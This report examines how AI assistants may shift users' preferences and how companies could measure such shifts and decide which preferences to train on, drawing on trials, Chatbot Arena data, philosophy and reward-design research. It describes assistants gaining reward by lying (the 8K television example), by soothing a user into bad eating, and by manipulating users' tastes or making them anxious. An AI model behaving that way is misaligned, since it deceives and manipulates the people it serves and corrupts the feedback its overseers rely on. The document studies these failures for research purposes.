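The main contrast is between the warm group's 64% and the plain group's 52%, a difference of 12 points. On the scale inside σ, their preferences are 0.58 and 0.08, so the two kinds of exposure have moved the groups 0.50 apart. Comparison with the unexposed group suggests that the warm assistant increased the taste for warm answers by 9 points and the plain one reduced it by 3. Without an unexposed group, a company might attribute all 12 points to the warm assistant.

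If each person makes one choice, the number needed per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.12² ≈ 261.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12 points. Asking each person about several pairs would reduce the number of people needed, though not in proportion, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Detecting the 9-point difference would take about 460 people per group, and the 3-point difference about 4,300. A trial with 260 people per group could therefore show that the two assistants have different effects but leave unclear whether the plain one had any effect.

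These numbers are small for a company like Meta, which tested its heart-trained assistants on at least a million prompts per version. The harder part is probably keeping people on their assigned assistant for months and then persuading them all to take the test.

Google has used the same logic for search advertising. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes giving groups of users different versions of Google's advertising for about three months, then giving everyone the same version. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had seen before. To follow the change as it happened, the team also gave the new version to a fresh random set of users each day, for that day only, and compared them with people who had been using it for weeks.

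Hohnhold and colleagues found that users' willingness to click changed with the quality of the ads they had seen, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years. The researchers had first considered using a statistical model to adjust for other changes, but found this "basically impossible". Their results show that a large company can measure the effects of past exposure, but because they concern clicks on ads, they don't show how people's taste in answers changes.

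### What unchanged models reveal about raters

Without a randomised trial, a company can look for shaping by having users rate the same saved answers, called *anchor items*, again over time. Chen and colleagues did something similar with 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They used only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, and tracked the votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters could choose an answer, call a tie or say that both answers were bad.

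For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The raw share across the whole site barely changed, from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end, although the models had improved so much that a typical one from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the first. Users' standards seem to have risen along with the models' quality, leaving the ratings almost unchanged.

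Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, which was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts. Changes in who votes don't explain all of it either. Chen and colleagues compared the same voter's votes on the same pair of models more than a month apart and found a rise of 2.30 points a month. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, so they probably acquired at least part of their higher standard elsewhere.

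Among votes that picked a winner, however, the share won by the stronger model showed no trend in 2024. This fits the Bradley-Terry model, in which choices depend only on the difference between two scores, so a general rise in standards that lowers both scores equally has no effect. A growing taste for flattery would affect these choices, but the Arena analysis could miss it because it measures only how often the stronger model wins.

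This is good evidence that raters changed, but it doesn't establish what changed them. The average strength of models on Arena rose in almost perfect correlation with time, so Chen and colleagues can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over those months. They also lack records of which other assistants voters used. They can't tell from the votes whether people raised their standards or became better at noticing flaws. Arena identifies voters by network address, so two people may sometimes be counted as the same voter.

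Shared anchors can correct part of the drift. For each of 18 models with many votes, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change using only pairs that didn't include that model. Subtracting this change reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without the correction, anyone tracking how often voters rejected each model would have concluded that 17 of the 18 had become worse. The correction works because the drift was common to nearly all the models, so it would not remove a taste for one assistant's style.

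A company might avoid the wait by showing anchor items to new and long-standing users on the same day. But the long-standing users may be those who liked the assistant's style from the start. Following the same people over time removes this difference, but their length of use then increases with the date, so a change in their ratings caused by a rival's new release could look like an effect of use.

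### Releases, rollouts and doses

If users switch to a new version of an assistant on a known date, the company can treat the switch as a natural experiment and compare ratings of anchor items just before and just after. This works best for sudden effects, and shaping is probably gradual. A release also brings publicity and new users, which could also change the ratings.

The Arena data show why shaping is hard to detect. "Both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by 5.0 points when one version of GPT-4o arrived, but fell by 1.3 when a version of GPT-4 Turbo arrived. The largest change coincided with a surge in traffic. Arena also provides a small randomised experiment, because the site chooses which models each voter sees. Seeing stronger models in one comparison didn't make people harsher in the next. This is evidence against an immediate contrast effect, but months of use could still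 change how people judge.

Releasing a version to only some users gives the company a comparison group. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe how Microsoft uses such groups to estimate what users learn over time. If T is the average result for people with the new version and C the average for people with the old one, the estimate at time t is

(T_t − T_1) − (C_t − C_1).

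This method is called *difference-in-differences* because it subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. In one test, Microsoft replaced a button for Outlook.com on its news page with a button for its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank day by day. Sadeghi and colleagues think that people who expected Outlook clicked in confusion until they learned that the button had changed.

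In the UK trial of warm and cold assistants, the gap in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points to 4, which gives an estimate of −7 points. The calculation removes influences that affected both groups equally, such as a change of season, but not those that affected them differently. For example, participants chose their topics from a list of 25. If they discussed their favourites first and the later topics suited a warm assistant less well, the gap would have narrowed without any change in taste.

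Switching groups to the new version at different times avoids some of this risk, because researchers can compare people with long and short exposure on the same day. But it also splits users into many small groups. In a simulated 14-day test by Sadeghi and colleagues, the standard error for how fast an effect faded was about 40 times larger with this design than with difference-in-differences.

Another approach is to look for a *dose-response* pattern, in which more exposure goes with a larger shift. In ordinary logs, though, the heaviest users may be the people who liked the assistant most to begin with. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem in the UK trial by randomly assigning how warm the AI was. They found that moderate warmth appealed most, so a company that looked only for a steady rise could overlook a real effect. The researchers didn't randomise the amount of use. The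 odds that people would stay to say goodbye to their AI were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one, but these were separate studies, so the researchers don't treat the difference as causal.

### When people drop out

Dropout can bias even a randomised trial. Suppose 55% of each group prefers warm answers and nobody's taste changes. In the warm group, 90% of the people who prefer warmth finish the trial, but only 62% of the others do, so 64% of those who finish prefer warm answers. In the plain group, 80% of the people who prefer warmth finish and 90% of the others do, so 52% of those who finish prefer warm answers. Dropout alone then produces the entire 12-point difference in the example.

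A common correction gives extra weight to people who stayed and resemble those who left. If only half of the light users finish, each one who does counts twice. People who finish sometimes use AI much more than people who don't. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey in which 81.4% of those who completed every section used AI assistants daily, compared with 28.7% of those who completed only part. But weighting by use won't help if the light users who disliked warmth left and those who liked it stayed. To correct for that, the company would need to have recorded whatever made people leave.

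*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) deals with the harder case, in which the chance of giving a rating depends on what the rating would be. Its method adds rough estimates of how often satisfied users press thumbs-up and how much more readily dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. In simulations, its estimates of average quality came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true value. Errors of that size could hide a 12-point effect or be mistaken for one. The method corrects only for who gives ratings, so any change in raters' tastes would remain in the result.

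Keeping people in the trial is safer than correcting for their absence. In the worst case, everyone who left the warm group would have chosen plain answers, and everyone who left the plain group would have chosen warm ones. If 10% of each group left, the warm group would still be slightly ahead in that case (57.6% against 56.8%), but if 15% left, the result would reverse. Keeping dropout this low is hard but possible, since 91% of the people who began conversations in the UK trial reached the final session, with no sign that any version lost more people than the others.

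### How close researchers have come

No company appears to have published a randomised test of this kind for an AI assistant, but several recent studies include some of the necessary parts.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed up with 530 of the 1,500 people who had contributed to the PRISM dataset in 2023 by describing in a few sentences how they wanted an AI to behave. Two years later, their use of AI had risen sharply, yet 92% still endorsed their descriptions. This is evidence against a wholesale change in what people say they want. But someone can still endorse "be honest and friendly" after her idea of a friendly answer has changed, and people may be reluctant to reject their own words. The participants also chose which assistants to use in the meantime, so even if their preferences had changed a lot, the cause would have been unclear.

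In the randomised trials, participants did not all judge the same set of answers. In the UK trial, researchers randomly assigned people to a warm or a cold assistant, but participants rated only the one they had used. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, Shi and colleagues randomised the topics of conversation and then asked people whom they would confide in.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran both parts of the test, a three-week trial and a blind choice between three assistants, but used different people for each. If the trial participants had made the same blind choice on the last day, the researchers could have compared how many picked the sycophantic assistant after each kind of exposure. With 1,364 people in four groups of similar size, each group would have had about 340, more than the 260 needed to detect a difference of 12 percentage points.

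## Can shaped preferences be told from considered ones?

A randomised test can show that an assistant changed what its users prefer, but not whether the company should train on the new preference or discount it. Suppose the user with the business plan would choose candid comments over agreeable ones 60% of the time on her first day, but after a month with an agreeable assistant, she chooses the agreeable ones 60% of the time. She may have found out what she likes by trying it, as people often do, or she may have picked up a bad habit.

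### Learning and distortion

Her month could have gone in several ways. Perhaps she used to abandon her plans after the first round of criticism, and with an encouraging assistant she has finished four drafts. In that case, her first-day preference was a guess about how she would react, and her current one is based on experience. Or perhaps the assistant told her that an unrealistic sales forecast was sound, and she likes its comments because she believes them. Or perhaps nobody misled her and her work didn't improve, but she got so used to praise that criticism now stings.

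Her votes would be the same in each case, but the company would want to follow a change that came from learning and ignore one that came from being misled. The explanations can also be true at the same time, since someone can finish more drafts and overrate them all.

An experiment on moral choices shows that choices alone reveal little about why people change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues analysed 404 people who chose between hypothetical patients for a kidney transplant in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

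Keswani and colleagues found that 196 people, in two groups, tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case an AI system should probably learn from their earlier choices. Or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case it should learn from the later ones. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, even with hundreds of choices from each person.

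### What she would want if she knew more

Philosophers and economists have long looked for a way to judge what people want other than by what they choose. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* distinguishes a person's actual preferences from her *informed preferences*, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for a drug that would do nothing for it, but his informed preference is for the drug that works.

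This standard works well for the false sales forecast. If the user would stop preferring the agreeable comments once she learned that the forecast was wrong, her preference was mistaken. Harsanyi adds that people want real success and respect, even if an illusion would feel the same. The user may therefore value praise much less once she learns that the assistant praises everyone. Kanwal and Tran cite a similar effect from their own earlier research, in which correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed their educational preferences.

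Knowing a fact may not be enough if the person never thinks about it. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt therefore proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. On his account, a desire is rational if it would survive this procedure.

The main objection is that learning the facts may not change a badly formed preference. The user who merely got used to praise can know everything about her month and still find candour unpleasant. Brandt accepts that a desire counts as rational if no amount of information would remove it, however it arose. Harsanyi is stricter and also excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands or a taste someone fakes because it is fashionable. He recognises that conditioning can mislead people too, as when someone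 dislikes a stranger who has the same accent as a bad teacher.

Informed preferences can also change over time. Harsanyi credits Brandt with pointing out this difficulty, and avoids it by using only the person's present informed preferences. But the user might prefer candour on her first day and agreeable comments on her thirtieth, even if she knew all the facts both times. Harsanyi's standard would endorse each preference on the day she holds it, which doesn't help a company decide whether to follow the change.

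### Whether she wants to have the preference

Another approach considers what she thinks of her own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described people as having *second-order volitions*, or wishes about which of their desires should move them to act. An unwilling addict takes a drug but wishes the craving didn't control him. His will isn't free, according to lecture notes from Pomona College, because it is not the will he wants to have.

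If the user picks the agreeable comments every evening and wishes she didn't, she resembles the unwilling addict, and the company has a good reason to discount her votes. If she is glad to have become someone who responds to encouragement, it has a reason to count them. Harsanyi similarly thinks that if an addict concludes after careful thought that he should quit, and seeks help, that is his real preference, but that we also have to accept it if he concludes he is better off continuing. People in similar situations can reach different conclusions. Most dying patients in severe pain would probably want to keep taking painkillers, but Freud reportedly refused strong ones because he wanted to think clearly.

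It isn't obvious why a second-order volition should take precedence over other desires. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that it is just another desire, and the person might have a third-order desire that conflicts with it. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, also thinks that Frankfurt's essay creates its own dilemmas.

Many users may also have no second-order view about an assistant's tone. Frankfurt used the word *wanton* for someone who "does not care about his will" (quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*). Most people are probably wantons about some small matters. If a company asked them whether they wanted to like warm comments, they might form an opinion on the spot, and the company's wording could influence that opinion as easily as it influences a rating.

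### How the preference arose

Other philosophers look at a preference's history. Jon Elster's chapter "Sour grapes", in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), takes its title from the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called preferences *adaptive* when people unknowingly stop wanting what they can't have. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want something else.

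Suppose the user's assistant had no candid setting, and she came to think candid comments were never worth having. Elster suggested that adaptation tends to reverse when the options change, whereas learning usually doesn't. If she wants candour again as soon as a candid setting appears, she had probably adapted rather than learned. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives adaptive preferences as one reason AI shouldn't simply follow people's behaviour, since data on what people choose can reflect entrenched discrimination.

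Elster's idea applies better when candour is scarce than when praise is abundant. If she could have switched to candid comments at any time, they weren't out of reach. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) offers a broader test. Roughly, a preference is autonomous if the person didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect on that process without self-deception or interference.

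A process can fail Christman's test even when every comment was accurate. If the company secretly increased the praise to stop her cancelling her subscription, she might well have resisted had she known. If she turned on an encouraging mode to get herself through a difficult draft, she approved of the process from the start. But people can resist a process and later be glad of the result. A child who hates her piano lessons may grow up to love music, and it would be odd to discount that love because she hated the lessons.

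### Whether the preference is good for her

All these standards depend in some way on the person's own judgement. Objective accounts instead rely on a view of what makes a life go well. In their introduction, Sen and Williams argue that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it. People living under severe oppression may not dare to want freedom, or may lack the experience to want it.

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) lists capabilities that everyone should have, even people who have learned to live without them. They include bodily health, practical reason and relationships with others. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) sets a narrower test for when outsiders should question a preference. The preference must conflict with basic flourishing, have formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and be one the person would probably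 give up in better conditions. Khader wants outsiders to work this out with the person instead of deciding for her.

Objective accounts of flourishing are most useful in severe cases. Someone whose assistant has gradually talked her out of seeing her friends may know the facts, approve of the change and have no complaint about how it happened. An objective account can still explain what is wrong. It is less useful for ordinary feedback, because a taste for warm comments rarely threatens anyone's basic flourishing. It also requires someone to decide what flourishing includes, which raises the problem of paternalism again.

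*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies the capability approach to AI, distinguishing the satisfaction of an induced preference from the flourishing that comes with a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. It warns that an AI system could serve someone's stated goal while making them less able to change it. For the user with the business plan, enjoying praise is therefore less of a concern than losing the ability to use criticism. She could test this ability by showing the plan to a blunt investor and seeing whether she can use the response to improve it.

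### When the judge has changed too

Deciding whether a preference is considered relies on the person's own reflection, but her month with the assistant may also have changed how she reflects. If the assistant has taught her to see criticism as unkind, she may reflect carefully and conclude that her new taste is an improvement.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging healthy habits. She ends up eating badly without guilt and endorses what the assistant did, although she might have been horrified by this at the start.

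Kanwal and Tran's condition of reflective endorsement uses a person's preference state at the end, θ_T, to measure her dissatisfaction with the whole course of events. An assistant can therefore meet the condition by treating her well or by changing θ_T until she no longer objects. They mention that developers could instead require endorsement throughout a period, which would help if her standards changed late but not if they changed in the first few days. Their separate condition on factual errors gives firmer protection, because the evidence about a sales forecast, for example, doesn't depend on what she likes. It doesn't apply to matters of taste.

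Using her first-day judgement avoids the circularity, but it makes her least experienced judgement decisive and risks locking in her old preferences.

A randomised trial could provide some independent evidence. Suppose one group spends a month with an agreeable assistant and another with a candid one. Both groups then read how tastes changed in each group and say which change they would welcome. If 80% of each group welcome the change they went through themselves, endorsement mostly follows exposure, and the company learns very little from it. If 80% of the group with the agreeable assistant and 70% of the group with the candid one welcome a greater taste for agreeable comments, approval depends much less on having gone through the change. Both groups could still share a bias from their culture or from earlier assistants.

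Some endorsements are worth more than others, despite the circularity objection. People always have to use some of their beliefs to check others, and they still discover mistakes. A month of praise probably didn't change the user's arithmetic, her wish for funding or her sister's opinion of the plan, so she can use them to examine her new taste. The problem is worse if the same assistant also does her arithmetic, sets her goals and has replaced her conversations with her sister. Carroll and colleagues doubt there is a definitive answer to which of a person's changing preferences should count, but they point out that people help each other in acceptable ways without one.

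### Choices that no framing reverses

Economists met a related problem when they found that defaults and wording affect people's choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose relying only on choices that stay the same in every relevant situation. They describe a situation by its options, X, and an *ancillary condition*, d, which may affect the choice but shouldn't affect how a planner judges the outcome. The order of the options is an example. If C(X, d) contains whatever the person is willing to choose, then x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P* y, when

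y is not in C(X, d) for any relevant situation that offers both x and y.

If the user picks the agreeable comments in either order and under every wording, she unambiguously chooses them. If one wording makes her pick the candid comments instead, P* doesn't rank the two. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never forms a cycle, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, however erratic the choices. Because the standard is strict, P* may leave many options unranked.

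They also allow a planner to ignore choices people made while misunderstanding their options. In their example, someone picks one option after hearing the whole description and another when part of it is written down. If the room was too dark to read in, the planner should go by the first choice. By the same reasoning, a company could leave out the user's votes for comments that contained invented praise from investors. A short quiz might show whether she had believed the praise.

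The month itself is harder to classify. If past use of an assistant is an ancillary condition, like the order of the options, her choices on the first and thirtieth days conflict and P* doesn't rank the comments. But Bernheim and Rangel don't treat hunger as an ancillary condition, because a hungry person benefits more from food. A user who has come to enjoy warmth may likewise benefit more from it. We can't tell from her choices whether the month is more like the order of the options or hunger.

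She could perhaps decide which of her choices should count. Bernheim and Rangel reject this as a general solution, because a choice between choices is only another choice, made at a particular time and in particular circumstances. Justifying it would take a further choice, which would need justifying in turn, with no logical stopping point. This is the economic counterpart of the objection to second-order volitions.

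### People who choose the same way under both frames

Bernheim and Rangel's method works best when the same person chooses in several situations. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what researchers can learn when each person chooses only once. They use the word *frame* for a feature of the situation that affects choices but not preferences.

Suppose that a company offers its users an agreeable setting, A, and a candid setting, B. It makes A the default for a random half of them and B the default for the rest. A is chosen by 70% when it is the default and by 45% when B is. If nobody chooses against the frame, meaning that nobody picks a setting only when it is not the default, there are three kinds of user:

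| Kind of user | When A is the default | When B is the default | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | A | A | 45% |
| Always chooses B | B | B | 30% |
| Follows the default | A | B | 25% |

The company can't tell which kind any particular user is, but it can work out the shares. Those who choose A when B is the default must be people who always choose A (45%), and those who choose B when A is the default must always choose B (30%). The consistent group is therefore 75% of users, and the share of them who prefer A is

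0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%.

The settings chosen by the other 25% don't reveal what they prefer. If they all prefer A, 70% of users do, and if they all prefer B, only 45% do, so the company doesn't know which setting most people prefer. It could assume that they resemble the consistent group, which would make the overall figure 60%, or that they have no preference that matters, but it can't check either assumption against their choices. If some people do choose against the default, the share who prefer A could be anywhere from 15% to 100%.

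Goldin and Reck applied the method to a company pension plan. Participation was 49.1% when employees had to sign up and 85.9% when the employer enrolled them automatically. The calculation implies that 63.2% of employees would have made the same decision either way, and that 77.7% of these preferred to take part. But groups of employees who were less affected by the default were also keener on the plan, so those who followed the default were probably less keen. Goldin and Reck adjusted for age, sex, race and pay and estimated that 70.9% of those who followed the default preferred to take part. A different model of why people follow defaults gave 56.1%.

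They also suggest learning about the inconsistent group by making it easier to choose well. Suppose the company gives some users time to try both settings, and 60% of them then choose A when A is the default, while 50% choose A when B is the default. The share who always choose A has risen from 45% to 50%, and the share who always choose B from 30% to 40%. So of the 15% who have become consistent, a third prefer A and two thirds prefer B. This works only if trying the settings helps people act on their preferences without changing them, and trying out an assistant might also change them.

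The method has a more serious limit for shaped preferences. Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same option under both frames prefer it, and they point out that this fails when a bias affects both frames. Suppose a month of praise moves 15% of users from always choosing B to always choosing A. If 30% always chose A and 45% always chose B beforehand, the method's estimate of the share of consistent users who prefer A would rise from 40% to 60%. The shift could not be detected from the new data alone.

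A company could instead compare people with different exposure. In the earlier hypothetical trial, 64% chose the warm answer after using a warm assistant and 52% after using a plain one. If using the warm assistant never pushed anyone towards the plain answer, 52% would choose the warm answer after either assistant, 36% would choose the plain one, and the choice of the other 12% would depend on which assistant they had used. The company could then limit its difficult judgements to that 12%. But people in the UK trial seemed to tire of warmth, so exposure may well push some people away from it. The 12-point difference could then come from 20% of users moving towards warmth and 8% moving away. Exposure also isn't a frame in Goldin and Reck's sense if it changes what people want. In their example, someone who chooses ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter has preferences that change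 with the season.

### Turning the tests into measurements

A company can test whether a user's preference survives some conditions that should weaken a distorted one, although nobody can give her all the relevant facts or an unbiased point of view. Each test is more informative if a second group of users has spent the month with a candid assistant.

**Delayed re-rating** means showing her the same two sets of comments again some weeks later, ideally after she has taken the plan to investors. If she still prefers the agreeable comments once she knows how the plan fared, that is evidence she learned something. The evidence is weaker if she has used the same assistant in the meantime, because it has continued to influence her. People also tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, and Kanwal and Tran report that this effect is strongest when the original preference was weak. Some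 changes of mind will be noise. If 15% of people reverse their choice after a day, a reversal rate of 18% after two months is weak evidence that preferences really changed.

With **disclosure of the influence**, the company tells her that her assistant tended to agree with her and that people who used it came to like agreement more. If she keeps her preference, she meets part of Christman's test, though she may believe that the influence worked only on other people. If she drops it, she may have recognised a distortion, or she may dislike having been influenced by a company. Telling the other group that candour had influenced them would help to separate these two explanations. If both groups turn against whatever they had been using, they are probably reacting to the disclosure itself.

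For a **comparison with her stated aims**, the company must ask her on the first day what she wants the comments for. If she wants funding, reviewers who don't know which assistant she used can score her plan. If her finished plans are as good or better, that would suggest the encouragement helped. If they are worse but she rates them more highly, that would suggest distortion. However, people may state respectable aims that they don't hold, and their aims can change for good reasons. She might also enjoy agreeable comments for their own sake, in which case a plan of the same quality wouldn't show that her preference was mistaken.

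**Time away from the assistant** is a rough version of Elster's test. If her taste for agreeable comments fades during a month without them, it was probably a habit. If it lasts, she may have learned something. But a false belief about her sales forecast can easily outlast a month, and a useful lesson can fade if she stops practising it. A test in the first few days could also measure how much she misses the assistant, which is closer to wanting than to liking. Whatever she uses during the break will influence her too.

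In **structured deliberation**, she sees both sets of comments, hears the best case for each, checks the factual claims and gives her reasons before choosing again. If she keeps her new preference for reasons that turn out to be true, such as having finished more drafts, that counts in its favour. But the organisers choose which arguments she hears, and if the agreeable assistant runs the session, it may shape the result. More thought also doesn't guarantee a more settled view. In the kidney experiment, people who took longer over the repeated comparisons were slightly less consistent, even after adjusting for how hard they found the comparisons.

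These measurements go wrong in different ways, so it helps to compare their results. If her preference survives a month away but disappears when she learns that the forecast was wrong, the company should probably discount it, because it rested on a false belief. If it survives the correction but fades during the month away, she had probably got used to praise, and the company has to decide whether to serve a pleasant habit. If it survives disclosure, time away and deliberation, and her plans are no worse, the company has little reason to treat it as less her own than the taste she had before using the assistant.

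*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) asks whether the "true" values behind people's answers correspond to anything real, and whether someone with the power to correct feedback could abuse it by removing inconvenient answers. A company could do this by testing only the preferences it dislikes. This would be harder if the company had to choose its tests and thresholds before seeing the results, and apply them to a taste for candour as well. The user's first-day preference might also fail these tests, for example if a harsh manager had taught her to distrust kind comments.

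## What should an assistant be trained on when preferences have moved?

A company that knows its assistant has shifted its users' preferences still has to choose which preferences to train the next version on. It could use what the user with the business plan wanted on her first day, what she wants now, or what she would have wanted without the assistant. Scoring responses by her preferences at the time, at the start or in retrospect can reward an assistant for changing her preferences or for keeping them from changing. Carroll and colleagues compare these three ways of scoring with five others, most of which try to limit the assistant's influence or find a better judge.

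### Five more objectives

In the table, R_θ(t) is the score that a person in evaluative state θ would give step t, and Σ adds up the expected scores over all steps. "Inaction" means the system always does nothing.

| Objective | Formula | Aim | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-shift reward | Maximise Σ R_θ(t), weighting each θ by its probability at step t under inaction | Use the preferences she would have had without the system | Gives no credit for improving her preferences, and can still influence her |
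| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise Σ R_θ_t(t), while keeping the probabilities of all paths of θ the same as under inaction | Please her at each step without changing her | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Maximise R_θ_t(t) at each step separately | Remove any reward for later changes in her | Can still change her, and can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | Maximise Σ R_θ*(t) for one chosen state θ* | Use the judgement that deserves most trust | Someone has to choose θ*, and the system may still move her away from it |
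| Unambiguous desirability | Σ R_θ(t) is at least as high as under inaction for every reachable θ | Allow only influence that all her possible selves accept | Often allows only inaction |

If several policies meet the last condition, Carroll and colleagues choose one that can't be improved for one possible self without making it worse for another.

Natural-shift reward protects Bob, who would keep his original outlook if the system left him alone, so the best policy never shows him conspiracy theories. That policy also never nudges Diana to exercise, because she would stay tired without the nudge. Natural-shift reward does badly with Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. He would keep dreaming without the system, so the objective rewards pushing him into poetry.

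A system trained on myopic reward also leaves the original Bob alone, but it keeps showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them. With privileged reward, the company could use the considered preference of the user with the business plan, if it could find that preference. Even then, pursuing the preference could change it, as with Derek's ambition.

### Why caution can forbid almost everything

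Constrained real-time reward rules out any change in the user's evaluative state that wouldn't have happened without the assistant. This state includes beliefs and moods, so an assistant that taught a user to read a cash-flow forecast could break the rule even if she had asked for the lesson. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best policy under this objective is to do nothing.

Unambiguous desirability allows some influence, but it gives a veto to every state the person could reach. Suppose the user's possible selves score three kinds of comments as follows, compared with getting no comments at all:

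| Possible self | Candid | Flattering | Warm but candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| On her first day | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| After a month of praise | −1 | +4 | +1 |
| After a month of insults | −2 | −2 | −2 |

If only the first two selves were possible, the assistant could give warm but candid comments. The third self wants no comments from anyone, so including her rules out all three kinds of comment. She counts as reachable because an assistant that insults people would produce her, even if the company would never release one.

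Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. But passing doesn't guarantee that the influence is good. In one of their examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can get him to drink two by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. All his possible selves prefer this to his drinking one unit, so the rule allows it. Yet his own score for each step falls from −1 to −5, partly because the system has made him anxious.

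### A penalty for moving people's tastes

A company could instead allow influence but make it costly. In their 2022 recommender study, Carroll and colleagues tried this with simulated users:

1. **They estimated how tastes change.** They trained a model on 7,500 histories of what users had seen and chosen. It inferred each user's current preferences and used them to predict her next choice.
2. **They forecast the effect of a new recommender.** The model predicted a choice, added it to the user's history and repeated the process, which gave an estimate of where her preferences would go.
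3. **They penalised departures from trusted baselines.** They scored each recommender by how well users' choices suited three sets of preferences: their current ones, their starting ones, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalised recommenders learned to maximise the sum of all three scores, and the others only the first.

The researchers made users more predictable when they held certain preferences, which gave a recommender a reason to move them there. The table gives the scores when the researchers used the users' true dynamics instead of the model's estimates:

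| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

For the long-term recommender, the penalty raised the sum of the scores from 6.33 to 16.05. Some increase was to be expected, because the penalised version learned to maximise that sum. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues consider this reduction slight, but a company might not.

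When the researchers used the learned model for both training and evaluation, it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17, more than twice the true value of 3.36. A company relying on such a model could therefore underestimate the harm its recommender was doing.

This method would be harder to apply to an assistant. Random recommendations roughly approximate having no recommender, but random answers would be useless. Kanwal and Tran propose a similar idea, a limit on influence, but haven't tested it. Williams and Carroll tested safeguards on language models, but their simulated users had fixed tastes. To penalise an assistant for shifting tastes, a company would need to know how people's ratings of the same answers change with use, which the trials described earlier didn't measure.

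### Ratings after the consequences

Other work with language models has changed *when* raters judge an answer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes foresight ratings, which are based on what the rater expects to happen, from hindsight ratings, which are based on what happened. An assistant can improve a foresight rating by making the rater too optimistic.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of those on sale has it. Buying a suitable television would be worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant lies that a television has 8K and she is 90% sure that it does, she expects buying it to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the assistant is honest, she buys nothing and gets 0. If she gives feedback immediately, she therefore rates the lie above the honest answer, although the purchase turns out to be worth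 −1.

Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate consequences instead of waiting for real ones. In their main experiment, an assistant could see the features and prices of three products, while a simulated customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one product or none. A language model acting as the customer compared two such conversations, either immediately or after learning how the purchase had turned out. The researchers trained each assistant on 10,000 comparisons.

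The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant can't improve it by lying. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the assistant's own model predicts the outcomes, as long as its prediction doesn't use the conversation.

Next, 200 people each shopped with one of two assistants, which gave prewritten answers. Those who bought a product learned whether it met their requirement and could return it.

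| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so a company that relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the more honest assistant.

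Training on hindsight also helped outside shopping, but it reduced sycophancy only slightly. On a standard test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on hindsight scored 0.667, and the version trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700.

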